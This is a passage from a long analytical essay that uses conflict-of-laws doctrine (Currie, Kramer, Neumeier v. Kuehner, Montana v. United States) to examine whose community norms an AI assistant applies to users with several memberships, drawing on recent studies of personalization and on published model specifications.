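An AI system can reduce this burden by first considering whom a false claim would hurt, as in the fourth remedy. If the nurse says confidentiality limits what she can tell her patient's brother about the prognosis, the assistant can take her word, because the claim only restricts her. If someone claims to be a nurse to get a blunter explanation of her own test results, a lie would mostly affect her. But if a claim would give someone access to another person's medical information, the assistant should require proof or give the answer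 it would give anybody.

### Evidence that would separate the remedies

Almost nobody has measured how often people change membership to change the rule that applies to them. New Lines relies on reports gathered over several years, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe the practice in Egypt without counting cases. The dates in court files would help. If most changes of denomination came in the few months before a suit, and most of the people returned to their old church after the judgment, they probably changed to come under a different rule. If the changes were spread over many years and lasted, Article 21 would mainly burden sincere converts.

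If the bill passes, researchers could also test its effect. Its drafters would expect fewer people to change denomination before suing for divorce, with no rise in other routes to divorce. Its critics would expect conversions to Islam and three-year separations to rise by about as much as changes of denomination fell, which would mean that Article 21 had mostly moved people from one route to another. Researchers could look for the same pattern after June 2008 by comparing Copts, whose grounds for divorce shrank, with members of other Orthodox churches whose rules stayed the same.

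An experiment would be easier with AI systems. A developer could pick a subject where mistakes do little harm and randomly assign users to one of three conditions: claiming a profession, such as nursing, changes nothing, changes the answer, or changes the answer only after a check. The rise in claims between the first two conditions would show how many people claim a profession to get a different answer. The developer could then audit a sample of claims against professional registers to estimate how many were false, and count the real nurses who gave up at the check. Both figures are needed because a check that stops every false claim could still do more harm than good if it turned away enough nurses.

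## When no community has an interest in the parties

A person can gain a better rule by changing membership only if some community's rule covers her dispute. Under the strict test, there are two easily confused situations in which no community has an interest. In the classic unprovided-for case, each party belongs to the community whose rule would hurt him. In an outsider case, at least one party belongs to neither community, as in three of the four no-interest pairings in the sixteen-case table.

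The difference matters for fairness. In a classic case, the loser at least loses under the law of his home state, whereas an outsider who loses has no such tie to the norm applied against him.

### A claim against a dead driver

In *Grant v. McAuliffe*, a 1953 California Supreme Court case, Californians collided in Arizona and one of the drivers died. Arizona law ended an injury claim when the person who caused the injury died, but California law let the claim continue against the estate. Currie thought Arizona had no interest in the case because everyone involved was from California.

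In the classic unprovided-for case, an Arizonan is hurt in Arizona and sues the estate of a Californian. Arizona's rule protects the heirs of dead Arizona drivers, and California's rule compensates injured Californians. Here the heirs are Californian and the plaintiff is from Arizona, so, as Currie wrote, "Neither state cares what happens." The example depends on where the accident happened. Roosevelt points out that Currie would have found a Californian interest if the crash had happened in California, because the state might then have to look after the injured visitor.

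### A passenger from Ontario

The New York Court of Appeals faced a real case of this kind nine years after *Babcock*. On May 7, 1969, Arthur Kuehner drove from Buffalo, New York, to Fort Erie, Ontario, and picked up Amie Neumeier, who lived there. They were driving to another place in Ontario when a train hit the car at a crossing and killed them both. Neumeier's widow sued Kuehner's estate in New York. Ontario had by then softened its bar on passengers' suits to allow recovery if the driver was grossly negligent, while New York required only ordinary negligence.

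If Ontario's statute was meant to protect Ontario drivers and insurers, as the judges in *Babcock* had supposed, applying it here would not have served that purpose, because Kuehner and his insurance were from New York. New York's rule was meant to help New York passengers, and Neumeier was not from New York.

By six votes to one, the judges applied Ontario law, which left the widow to prove gross negligence. Chief Judge Fuld (1972), in *Neumeier v. Kuehner*, who had also written the opinion in *Babcock*, adopted three rules for passengers' suits:

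1. If the passenger and the driver share a home state and the car is registered there, that state's law applies.
2. If the driver acted in his own home state and its law protects him, he is not liable under the passenger's law. If the passenger was hurt in her own home state and its law lets her recover, the driver normally cannot rely on his own.
3. Otherwise the law of the place of the accident normally applies, unless another law would better serve the purposes of the rules involved without disturbing the interstate system or creating great uncertainty.

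The case fell under the third rule. Fuld thought New York had no legitimate interest in shielding an Ontario passenger from Ontario's own policy, and he worried that widows like this one would seek out a generous court. He also observed that New York law would expose New Yorkers to more liability than Ontario drivers faced on the same roads. This is his best reason because it doesn't depend on knowing whom the Ontario statute was meant to benefit.

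Judge Bergan dissented. In 1969 the same court had refused to let a New York driver use Michigan's bar against a New York passenger, and Bergan thought that a plaintiff's rights should not depend on "where he happens to live". If Kuehner had also been carrying a friend from Buffalo who was killed, for example, the friend's family could have recovered for ordinary negligence, while Neumeier's widow could not, even though the crash and the insurance were the same.

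The result also depends on what the Ontario statute was for. Trautman (1976), in *Rule or Reason in Choice of Law*, argued that two possible purposes, keeping down Ontario insurance rates and protecting Ontario drivers from ungrateful guests, gave no reason to protect a New York driver. Only a policy of penalising the ungrateful guests themselves would do so, and Trautman thought that even this would have to compete with New York's policy of treating local and outside plaintiffs alike. Twerski (1973), in *Neumeier v. Kuehner*, a comment on the case, doubts that judges should read such statutes so narrowly. Ontario's lawmakers may have had a local motive, but their rule applied even where the driver had no insurance or both people were dead, so that collusion was impossible.

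### A wife from Washington

In 1973 the Oregon Supreme Court decided a case with the same pattern and reached the opposite result. A truck driver from Oregon, working for an Oregon company, had injured a Washington man in Washington. The man's wife, Ruby Erwin, sued in Oregon for loss of consortium, which is roughly the loss of a spouse's companionship and help. An Oregon statute gave wives this claim, but Washington's courts did not allow it.

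Justice Holman (1973), in *Erwin v. Thomas*, reasoned that Washington's rule protected Washington defendants, and the case had none. He thought Oregon's legislature was unlikely to have been concerned with every married woman in the country whose husband might be hurt outside Oregon. Because neither state had a vital interest, an Oregon court could do "what comes naturally" and apply Oregon law, which allowed Erwin's claim to go ahead.

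Six years earlier, the same court had refused this claim to an Oregon wife whose husband had been injured in Washington by a Washington defendant. That case was a true conflict, and the court deferred to Washington's interest in protecting its own people. Under the two rulings, a Washington wife received the benefit of the Oregon statute and an Oregon wife did not. Each ruling makes sense by itself, but the pair would be hard to explain to the Oregon wife. Justice Bryson, dissenting in *Erwin*, did not see how Oregon's legislature could confer rights on Washington wives.

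*Questions on (so-called) unprovided-for cases*, a law teacher's set of discussion points, raises the possibility that Washington's rule expressed a view of what spouses can claim through each other, rather than a policy of protecting defendants. Washington would then have had an interest in applying the rule to a Washington marriage, the case would have been a false conflict, and Erwin would have lost. An Iowa court had similarly held in 1971 that only the couple's home state was concerned with the rights of husband and wife. So whether a case counts as unprovided-for can depend on a judge's guess about an old rule's purpose.

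### Whether the law runs out

Currie defended his fallback on forum law partly as a matter of convenience. He gave a better reason in discussing *Walton v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1956), in which an Arkansas man sued a Delaware company in New York over an accident in Saudi Arabia. Neither side established what Saudi law was, and the court dismissed the claim. Currie admitted that New York had no interest in the accident, but he would still have applied New York law unless the company showed that Saudi Arabia had an interest. He argued that law is both an instrument of policy and a body of experience about settling disputes justly, so a court with no policy to serve should still draw on the experience in its own law.

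Larry Kramer, in *Interest Analysis and the Presumption of Forum Law* (1989), denied that any fallback was necessary. (He is not the Kramer who wrote about group interests in 1959.) In an ordinary lawsuit, the plaintiff has to identify a law that entitles her to win. If a passenger sues a bus company, and the law makes the company liable only when its driver was careless, she loses unless she alleges carelessness, and the court has still decided her case. Kramer thought the same was true when the facts involve two states. If neither state's law gives the plaintiff a right, she loses on the merits. On this view, Currie was wrong to assume that a court must choose a law before it can decide anything.

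In another 1989 article, *The Myth of the "Unprovided-For" Case*, Kramer considered each claim and each defence separately. As Roosevelt recounts, he found that the Arizonan in the *Grant* variant has a claim under Arizona law. The rule that ends claims at death is only a defence, and Arizona has no interest in extending it to a Californian estate. The plaintiff therefore wins, although she would have lost against an Arizonan's estate. In *Neumeier*, the same reasoning gives the widow Ontario's law of negligence without its protection for drivers. Erwin loses because Washington gave wives no claim and Oregon gave one only to Oregon wives.

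| Approach | Arizonan suing a Californian's estate | Neumeier's widow | Ruby Erwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum law (Currie) | Wins in California, loses in Arizona | Needs ordinary negligence in New York, gross negligence in Ontario | Wins in Oregon, loses in Washington |
| Claims and defences taken separately (Kramer's first analysis) | Wins | Needs ordinary negligence | Loses |
| Law of the place of the accident | Loses | Needs gross negligence | Loses |

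Kramer is right that a court can dismiss a claim without choosing a law, but dismissal favours whoever gains from leaving things as they are, usually the defendant. It is also hard to distinguish a missing claim from a defence. Ontario could have written its rule either as a defence for drivers or as a limit on what passengers may claim, and it would be strange if the widow's rights depended on the drafting.

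Kramer gave up part of this analysis. He thought the Privileges and Immunities Clause forbids discrimination against outsiders, and Arizona would be discriminating if it kept its defence for Arizonan estates and refused it to Californian ones. The Arizonan therefore loses after all, at least in an Arizona court. Under the same clause, an Oregon court cannot deny Erwin a claim that it would allow an Oregon wife. Roosevelt is troubled that plaintiffs would then win if, and only if, they sued in the defendant's home court. Currie's default produces the same pattern in the two-state cases, because in an unprovided-for case the defendant's home law is the one that allows the claim. Kramer gave a better reason for the results in the table's first row, but he didn't change them.

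Roosevelt takes equal treatment one step further. If Oregon has to offer its claim to wives from Washington, then Washington has to offer Oregonians on its roads the same protection from such claims that its own drivers enjoy. Both laws then give someone a right, so the unprovided-for case becomes a true conflict, although an unusual one in which each state's law works against its own resident. Roosevelt seems right that the gap came from Currie's assumption that states make these rules only for locals, but his argument does not settle whether Oregon's claim or Washington's defence should win.

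The argument also relies on a clause that protects citizens of American states, and Neumeier's widow was a citizen of Canada. Reese (1980), in *American Trends in Private International Law*, thought Currie would have helped her anyway. Currie could have used the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which is not limited to citizens, and attributed to New York the altruistic purpose of protecting everyone from careless New York drivers. Other supporters of interest analysis appealed to a policy New York and Ontario shared, compensating people hurt by negligence, and treated Ontario's bar as an exception for Ontario's drivers and insurers. Twerski persuasively answers that a judge cannot tell how altruistic a legislature is, and that New York and Ontario disagreed on the very question in dispute, whether a passenger could recover from a driver for ordinary negligence.

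Michael Green (2017), in *The Return of the Unprovided-For Case*, argues that the gap was real. Kramer showed that a court can always find policies that recommend some rule for such a case. But a policy is a reason for having a law, not a law, so a judge who relies on one is making law. Green concludes that interest analysis collapses if courts consult these free-standing policies, because the same policies bear on every other choice-of-law case and a court that consults them here has no good reason to ignore them elsewhere.

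The first part of this is convincing. Kramer reached one answer for the Arizonan and then the opposite answer once he considered equal treatment, so he does not seem to have discovered a rule that Arizona already had. The collapse is less certain. A defender of Currie could say that policies a legislature has enacted come first, and that other policies count only when the enacted ones do not settle the case. Judges fill gaps in domestic statutes in much this way without reconsidering the rest of the statute. The defender would still have to explain why a general policy of compensating the injured can decide *Neumeier* but is irrelevant when two people from Ontario crash in New York.

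### A court with no side of its own

In every case so far, the court sat in a state whose law one of the parties wanted. In *The Disinterested Third State* (1963), Currie considered a court whose own state has no interest in the case, while two other states have conflicting interests. He thought such cases rare and unpleasant, and suggested several ways of dealing with them.

The court should first try to send the plaintiff to a more suitable court, if that can be done justly. If not, it should check that the conflict is real. Currie admired how a federal judge in Maryland, Roszel Thomsen, had done this in 1963. A couple from Maine had collided in North Carolina with a Maryland company's truck. The wife sued the company, which wanted her husband, who had been driving, to share the damages. North Carolina allowed this, but Maine and Maryland did not, because neither let a wife sue her husband.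 Thomsen looked at the reasons for that rule, which were to keep peace in the home and to stop couples from colluding against an insurer. Neither applied, because the company had brought the husband into the case and he was suing it too, so the couple were on the same side. Thomsen let the company's claim proceed under North Carolina law.

If the conflict is real, Currie saw two possibilities. The judges could put themselves in Congress's place and pick the better rule for the country, as long as they admitted that they were making law. He called this "a heady wine" and feared that judges would come to like it. Or they could apply their own state's law, for the reason he had given in *Walton*. Currie leaned towards forum law, but thought it should match the law of one of the two states concerned. Suppose one state caps damages for a death at $15,000, another caps them at $30,000, and the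 court's own state has no cap. Currie thought an unlimited award was clearly unwarranted. The maximum should apparently be $30,000, since both states accept a limit and disagree only about the amount.

An AI system is often in the position of this third court, since it belongs to none of the communities whose norms clash. It can adopt the preliminary steps fairly easily, by referring a question to somebody better placed or by noticing that a community's norm does not extend to an outsider. Deciding as Congress would is harder, because a faith and a profession have no common legislature. A judge facing a conflict between Oregon and Washington law can at least try to imagine what Congress would want.

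### When a tribe may bind a non-member

Whether a community may bind an outsider at all is a separate question, which American law has addressed in detail for Native American tribes. The Crow Tribe in Montana banned hunting and fishing by non-members throughout its reservation, where non-members owned more than a quarter of the land. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the tribe could enforce the ban on tribal land but not on land that non-members owned. The Court said that a tribe's inherent powers generally do not extend to the activities of non-members, but it allowed two exceptions. A tribe may regulate non-members who enter into consensual relationships with it or its members, for instance through contracts or leases. It may also regulate non-members' conduct that threatens or directly affects its political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

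*Montana* concerns a tribe's power to regulate, not the choice between two valid laws, and it grew out of a history in which Congress and the courts cut back tribal authority. Its exceptions are still useful here because they make consent and effect reasons to bind nonmembers.

Consent has an advantage over membership as a reason for binding an outsider, since she could have refused, but it is hard to say how much she agreed to. In *Strate v. A-1 Contractors* (1997), a gravel truck had hit Gisela Fredericks's car on a state highway through a reservation in North Dakota. Neither she nor the trucking company belonged to the tribe. The company was working under a contract with a business that the tribe owned, but the Supreme Court held that this did not let the tribal court hear her claim, because the contract had nothing to do with her. In 2016 the Court split four to four over a suit in the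 tribal courts of the Mississippi Choctaw. A boy in a tribal job-training scheme said that the manager of a Dollar General store on the reservation had molested him. The tie left in place a lower court's ruling that the chain had consented by taking part in the scheme. The chain had not expressly agreed to a lawsuit of this kind, but it had chosen to bring the boy into its store under the tribe's scheme.

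Effect covers people who harm a community without ever dealing with it. Used alone, it covers almost everyone. Careless driving on a reservation endangers members of the tribe, but the Court in *Strate* refused to count that danger, because doing so would have left little of the general rule. A religious community could similarly complain that an outsider's criticism threatens its survival. Effect is a good reason to bind an outsider only if the harm is serious and someone other than the community judges how serious it is.

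With those limits, both seem better reasons than membership for imposing a norm on an outsider. In a dispute between a believer and a non-believer, the believer's membership shows at most that the norms of his faith may bind him.

The strict test overlooks that a forum can hold a member to his own community's norm in favour of an outsider, provided that the norm exists to protect people like her. Nobody needs a patient's consent, for example, before holding her doctor to the profession's rule on confidentiality. The forum should demand consent or a serious effect only before it applies a norm against the outsider. This would resolve many cases in which the strict test finds no interest. But as Fuld's point about New Yorkers on Ontario's roads illustrates, a member may also have a complaint if his own norms put him at a disadvantage among people who do not follow them.

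### What an AI system could fall back on

If these steps leave no norm to apply, an AI system still has to reply. The nearest thing to forum law is the set of norms chosen by the company that developed the model, or by the operator, the business that built an application on it. These norms have the practical merits Currie saw in forum law. They are always available, and users can often read them in advance.

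A company's norms lack much of what made New York law acceptable as a default. Judges and elected legislators developed New York's law over generations, and the legislature could change it if a court got a case wrong. Most of the people affected by a company's norms have no vote on them. A plaintiff who disliked New York law could also look for another court, while an outsider whom an AI system writes about, or replies to on somebody else's behalf, has no say in which system is used. The default may also decide many cases, because small communities have no interest in most disputes. Whoever writes the default would then settle most of those disputes, and a widely used model would apply the same default everywhere.

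Currie's own limit on forum law would reduce this power. A system could use its developer's norm only to choose between answers that at least one of the communities involved accepts. This would protect members of those communities, but an outsider may find every one of those answers unacceptable.

Another option is to apply norms that the communities share. If a profession and a faith that disagree about much else both condemn lying to a dying man's relatives, an outsider will probably condemn it too. Their agreement is some evidence of what the outsider would accept, though he never agreed to their norms. Twerski's criticism also applies here, because communities often agree on a principle but disagree on the point in dispute, as New York and Ontario did. A shared belief in compassion does not settle whether to tell the family or keep quiet. This fallback is useful when the agreement is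 specific, as when two states both cap damages.

The third candidate is a minimum protection for anyone affected, whatever they belong to. It might forbid deceiving people, exposing them to serious harm, or revealing what they told someone in confidence. Bergan's dissent rests on a similar idea, that a court owes something to everyone whose case it accepts. The minimum does not depend on finding anyone's interest, so it suits outsiders better than the other two candidates. Its weakness is that, in practice, the developer will again be the one who writes it. A short list leaves less room for the developer's own preferences than a complete code of conduct, but it leaves most questions open.

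A sensible order would be to apply the minimum first, then any specific norm the communities share, and only then the developer's norm. A system that applies the developer's norm should say that its answer comes from the company's policy. Currie asked judges for the same candour, and if Green is right that nobody finds the law in such cases, a user should know who made the rule being applied.

### What the brother can expect

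The dying patient's brother, who wrote to the nurse through the patient forum, belongs to none of her five communities. By using the forum, he accepted only its rules about posting, not the rules of her faith or profession. His message also has no serious effect on any of her communities.

None of this entitles the brother to the prognosis. The confidentiality rule governs the nurse's conduct, and it burdens him only by leaving him without information he had no right to. Kramer would probably say the matter ends there, because no norm gives the brother a claim. This is correct about the prognosis, but it does not settle how the nurse should answer him.

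If the assistant followed the operator's norms, its reply would depend on who built it. A hospital's version would keep the prognosis confidential, while a version built for members of the nurse's faith might encourage her to tell the family first. The nurse, the patient and the brother would be the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why the patient's privacy should depend on which application the nurse opened.

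Relying on the shared norms gives a steadier answer. Her five communities disagree about what she may tell the brother now, but presumably all of them allow her to ask the patient. Under the minimum protection, she also must not reveal what the patient has kept private or mislead the brother. The assistant would therefore draft much the same reply as before, without having to decide which community has an interest in the brother.

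If the patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, she cannot ask him, and the communities may no longer agree on any particular step. Some countries let clinicians tell close relatives what they need to know, while her faith calls for telling the whole family everything. The minimum protection still rules out disclosure to someone who may not be the brother, since a message on a patient forum is weak evidence of who sent it. The assistant could follow Currie's advice to the disinterested court and send the question elsewhere, by suggesting that the brother contact the ward, where staff can check who he is and apply the local rules.

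Researchers could test how much the choice of fallback matters by collecting disputes in which no community has an interest, giving them to the same model under different operators' instructions, and counting how often the outcome for the outsider changes. If it rarely changes, the worry about the builder's power is mostly theoretical. They could also check how often the communities involved share a norm specific enough to decide the case. If they usually do, an AI system would seldom need its developer's norms. If such norms are rare, the main question becomes what the minimum protection should include. The people to ask are those who might be on either side of such a message, because someone who does not know whether she will be the patient, the nurse or the brother has no membership to favour.

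## How AI systems handle users with several memberships

In the example so far, the AI assistant helping the nurse knows all her memberships and what each community expects. A real system that takes membership into account must work out which memberships a user holds, which of them matter to the request, and what those communities' norms are.

Mistakes accumulate over these steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system identifies each membership correctly 90% of the time and gets that community's norm right 90% of the time. If only one membership counts, and the system knows which one to look for, it gets both right 81% of the time. If all five of the nurse's memberships count and the mistakes are independent, it gets everything right only 35% of the time. If she chooses the membership, the system is right 90% of the time, because it only has to identify the norm. Counting every membership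 is the hardest approach because it requires the most correct judgments.

### Stated and unstated identities

A user may tell a system who she is, or the system may infer it from her name, her dialect or something she mentioned earlier. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) examines what happens when she never states it. The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of short conversations on the same topics. In one conversation of each pair, the user hinted at race, gender or age, for instance through food, hobbies or cultural references. Both conversations ended with a request for five films. The researchers ran 50 pairs for each of nine groups on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

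Hints that the user was Black, or was a child, changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White did not change any model's recommendations. This suggests that the models' ordinary recommendations already suited a White user, or at least the models' stereotype of one.

Yan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations in the two conversations. Larger differences in activations tended to accompany larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. When they removed the part of the activations associated with a hint, the hint often had less effect on the recommendations. On the models they tried, this worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that occasionally increased stereotyping. The method could in principle let a user switch off one identity and keep another, but so far this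 works only for some models and some traits.

The same identity can also have different effects depending on how the model learns of it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements with names and past conversations, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) added dialect, whose effects differed most from those of the other cues. This is probably because a name or dialect carries several pieces of information. A surname might suggest a religion, a nationality and a social class, and the answer doesn't show which of these the model used. The wording of the prompt also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models playing a person from a given group used fewer stereotyped words if the prompt conveyed the group through a name.

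Users can't easily notice any of this. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examined coding requests that included details about the user. The models mentioned the user's nationality more often in their reasoning than in their final responses, by 21.6 percentage points. A mention in the reasoning doesn't prove that nationality changed the code, but a user who sees only the response has no way to check. Culture can also affect the tone of an answer. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), models gave consistently lower scores for emotional intensity when the user's profile included a Confucian culture.

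### How much a membership predicts

An AI system that has correctly identified a user's religion might use it to predict what she would want. This works only if members of that religion largely agree with one another and differ from everyone else.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, measured this for Americans, using 15 rounds of a Pew survey panel from 2017 to 2021. For each group they calculated what share of its members would have to change their answers for the group to match the whole population. They then asked eight models how 1,000 people from the same group would answer. The averages for GPT-4o-mini, the model they studied most closely, were:

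| Trait | Share who would have to change their answer: real respondents | Same share in GPT-4o-mini's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Political party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |

Religion made the most difference overall, but fewer than one person in eleven would have to answer differently. GPT-4o-mini roughly reproduced the effects of religion and race but nearly doubled those of party and gender.

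Even a large difference between groups may barely help a system predict one person's answer. One survey question was whether people worried about paying their bills. In the whole population, the most common answer was "a little". Among people earning at least $100,000, 43% said "a little" and 45% said "not at all". To match everybody else, 22% of these high earners would have had to change their answers, which is a big gap for this survey. But giving a system a high earner's income would change its prediction from "a little" to "not at all" and raise its accuracy only from 43% to 45%.

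These figures concern opinions, but a community's norm may bind even members who disagree with it. A nursing code, for example, applies to a nurse whatever she thinks of it. The figures are therefore evidence mainly against systems that infer a user's wishes from her membership, and much less against systems that look up what a community requires of its members.

### Two identities in one prompt

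In 2024, Liu, Diab and Fried found that models were harder to steer towards personas with unusual combinations of traits, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. The models sometimes produced the stereotypical opinion instead. Rennard and Xypolopoulos have since also tested ordinary combinations and found that models mostly use one trait and neglect the other.

Their test relies on a model making characteristic mistakes about each group. It might, for example, exaggerate how many Republicans choose one answer and how many Black respondents choose another. If it uses both traits when simulating Black Republicans, it should make both mistakes, and if it uses only one trait, it should make only the mistakes tied to that trait. A single trait explained the result better than the two together in 75% to 81% of comparisons, depending on the model. The figure was 79% for GPT-5.5 and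 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested on two of the 15 survey rounds.

The raw percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the test picks the better-fitting single trait after seeing the result. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore simulated cases with known answers. A single trait fit best 40% of the time when the simulated model combined both traits, and 84% of the time when it used only one. On a scale from 0 (full combination) to 1 (a single trait), the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

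In real groups, unlike in the models, the opinions of people with two traits were close to the sum of each trait's separate effects. As a result, groups defined by three traits were about 2.5 times as distinctive as groups defined by one. The researchers also expressed each combination as a weighted sum of its two parts. The typical weight in real groups was 0.95 on each trait, while the two weights in the models typically totaled about 0.98, with 88% of that on one trait. Telling a model to combine the identities, or to reason step by step first, made almost no difference.

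This looks like the view that only one membership should count, but without a good way of choosing which. The trait the models kept was the one with more influence on real opinions only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% by chance. The models were most likely to drop race and religion, although these had the strongest influence on real opinions. If assistants treat users the same way, they would often ignore the nurse's faith without her or anyone else having decided that they should.

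That is still an inference. The study covered simulated answers to American survey questions, and a model might keep track of two identities better when advising someone on a concrete problem. The film recommendations give some further evidence, because when a conversation hinted at two identities, they changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes each identity produced alone. The differences inside the models did largely add up, so the models seem to have registered both identities but lost part of the effect while producing the answer. Part of that loss may be harmless, since a list of five films has limited room for change.

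Even a system that preserved both of the nurse's identities would need a way to choose between their norms, because blending does not work for a yes-or-no norm such as confidentiality. The membership weights of Tomašev and colleagues have the same limitation.

### Learning a norm by watching

Many communities never write their norms down. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether AI agents can learn such norms from how a community reacts. Two agents running GPT-5-nano discussed difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer running Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model, could improve its answers by reading their reasoning. The two agents shared that reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm, and otherwise replied "No response."

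The researchers used 48 norms that no model could have learned in training, or at least could not have associated with this community. One required messages to be longer than 400 words, and another required agents to write "brimble" instead of "because". Real communities have many norms that are nearly as arbitrary, such as dress codes and greetings.

Newcomers that only had a record of the last ten debates mostly failed. Their accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3, and using a Claude Sonnet model did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that edited the newcomer's message before sending it. They tried four designs:

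- Direct editing: rewrite the message to resemble messages from the community.
- Inferring and editing: write down the apparent rule first, then apply it.
- Theory of mind: keep track of what each of the other agents seems to believe the rule is.
- Contrast: compare messages that the community accepted with messages that it refused.

The extra component helped substantially, but how much depended on the model and the type of norm.

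A harder version gave individual agents habits that the community did not enforce. In one example, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but some agents also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component treated all four as required in every message. The components that best followed the real norm also tended to copy the largest number of irrelevant habits. Comparing accepted with refused messages reduced the copying but did not stop it.

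Wynn and colleagues then put copying at a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable psychology experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The newcomers kept copying, used up their words, and did worse on both the questions and the norm. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, both scores fell by more than half.

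This mistake matters more when people belong to several communities, because a member's odd habits often come from another membership. If most nurses on a ward share a faith, a system that learned by watching them could easily mistake a religious custom for a nursing norm and expect nurses outside the faith to follow it. The experiment had one community and one newcomer, so it doesn't show how an agent would handle two communities. A natural next step would be to introduce the newcomer to two communities, one that insists on "because" and one that insists on "brimble", and see whether it can keep them apart and what it does when both are listening.

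A system can also read some rules directly, such as a nursing code or a forum's posted rules. It will therefore probably represent professions and states more accurately than faiths whose expectations are mostly unwritten. A user who belongs to both kinds of community may get advice that favours the one that publishes its rules.

### Recognising norms in ordinary conversation

An AI system may know a norm but not notice when it applies to a conversation. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an existing collection of norms from different countries. The paper separates two kinds of norms. Some govern how people treat each other, such as how to address the eldest person in a household, and a system breaks these by giving bad advice. Others govern how the system should talk to its user, such as not asking about personal wealth uninvited, and a system breaks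 these through its own conduct.

For each norm they generated 40 prompts. These varied what the user wanted, how the norm came up, and whether the prompt named the country. One AI model then picked out the relevant norms, and another judged whether the answer violated them. The rates of violation were:

| Model | Norms between people, country not named | Norms between people, country named | Norms between user and AI, country not named | Norms between user and AI, country named |
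|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Telling the models which country's norms to apply clearly helped only Gemini, and only with norms between people. Claude's violations rose slightly. All three models broke fewer norms from countries such as the United States and Sweden than from China or South Korea. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. Human experts had not checked the AI judges, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the exact rates.

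Cheng and colleagues used countries to stand for cultures, although their scheme also allows for smaller groups. Each norm therefore belongs to one country, and an answer can pass by satisfying that norm alone. In their data, guests in Chile may arrive slightly late to a social gathering, while guests in Sudan should be on time out of respect for the host's preparations. Someone with ties to both countries can follow both norms by arriving on time, since the Chilean norm allows lateness but doesn't require it. An assistant that treated her only as Chilean might tell her not to hurry, and that answer would pass for Chile even if her host were Sudanese.

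### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now based on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The word "relevant" does not specify whose norms count when they differ.

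KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a section of OpenAI's new Model Spec on context, which includes memories and earlier conversations as well as the current one. Under it, a model should not use information "merely because it is available". It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. If something is unclear or sensitive, it should disclose its assumption or ask. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

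These rules come closest to the view that the person should choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out what a user could regret, but it should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts. Mowshowitz also explains that users can explicitly override some principles and that context alone can outweigh the weakest guidelines, but that only OpenAI sets the top-level rules.

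None of these provisions ranks one of a user's communities above another. If the nurse mentions both her profession and her faith and asks for "an appropriate reply", she could mean appropriate to either. The rule about unclear requests would presumably lead the assistant to ask her which she means. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the text is better evidence of what the company intends than of how its models will behave.

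Anthropic takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It wants Claude to help people on their own terms, avoid flattening the world's diversity, and, where feasible, act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept. This is closest to the view that every membership should count, and like Berman's version of that view, it describes an attitude more than a method. Anthropic gives no rule for a user whose own traditions conflict.

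Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its default behaviour within limits set by Anthropic, and their users can adjust it further within what the business allows. Claude's behaviour therefore depends on the application as well as the user, much as it would if membership were not the deciding factor. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and expects its content to shape Claude's behaviour directly, but accepts that Claude may not always live up to it.

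Both companies are also limited by what their models can do. A system can hardly treat two traditions fairly if it drops one of them before answering. It would be useful to know how often that happens with real requests. A developer could write pairs of messages that differ only in whether the user mentions her profession or her faith first, and count how often the order changes the advice.

### Who picks the jurisdiction

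A developer could avoid writing its own rules about whose norms apply by having its systems follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this idea, called legal alignment. An AI system would obey the rules that would apply to a person doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally bind the system. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues regard this as a minimum that other approaches can build on. Its main attraction is that, in a democracy, the rules come from a public process rather than a company.

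The system must then choose a country's law, and Kolt and colleagues suggest relying on established principles of conflict of laws. They list several possible connecting factors: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or the business deploying it is located, where the user is, and where the people affected are. In practice, the system could use live location data, information about the user, or an agreement that specifies which law applies.

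Nearly all of these are places, so the proposal comes closest to the view that membership should not decide. It improves on a test based only on the user because it also takes account of the people affected, who may be outsiders. But the list does not rank its items, and the places can easily be in different countries, as they were in the dispute over barcelona.com. If the nurse is travelling when she opens the application, her phone's location is a poor guide to what she may disclose about a patient on her ward.

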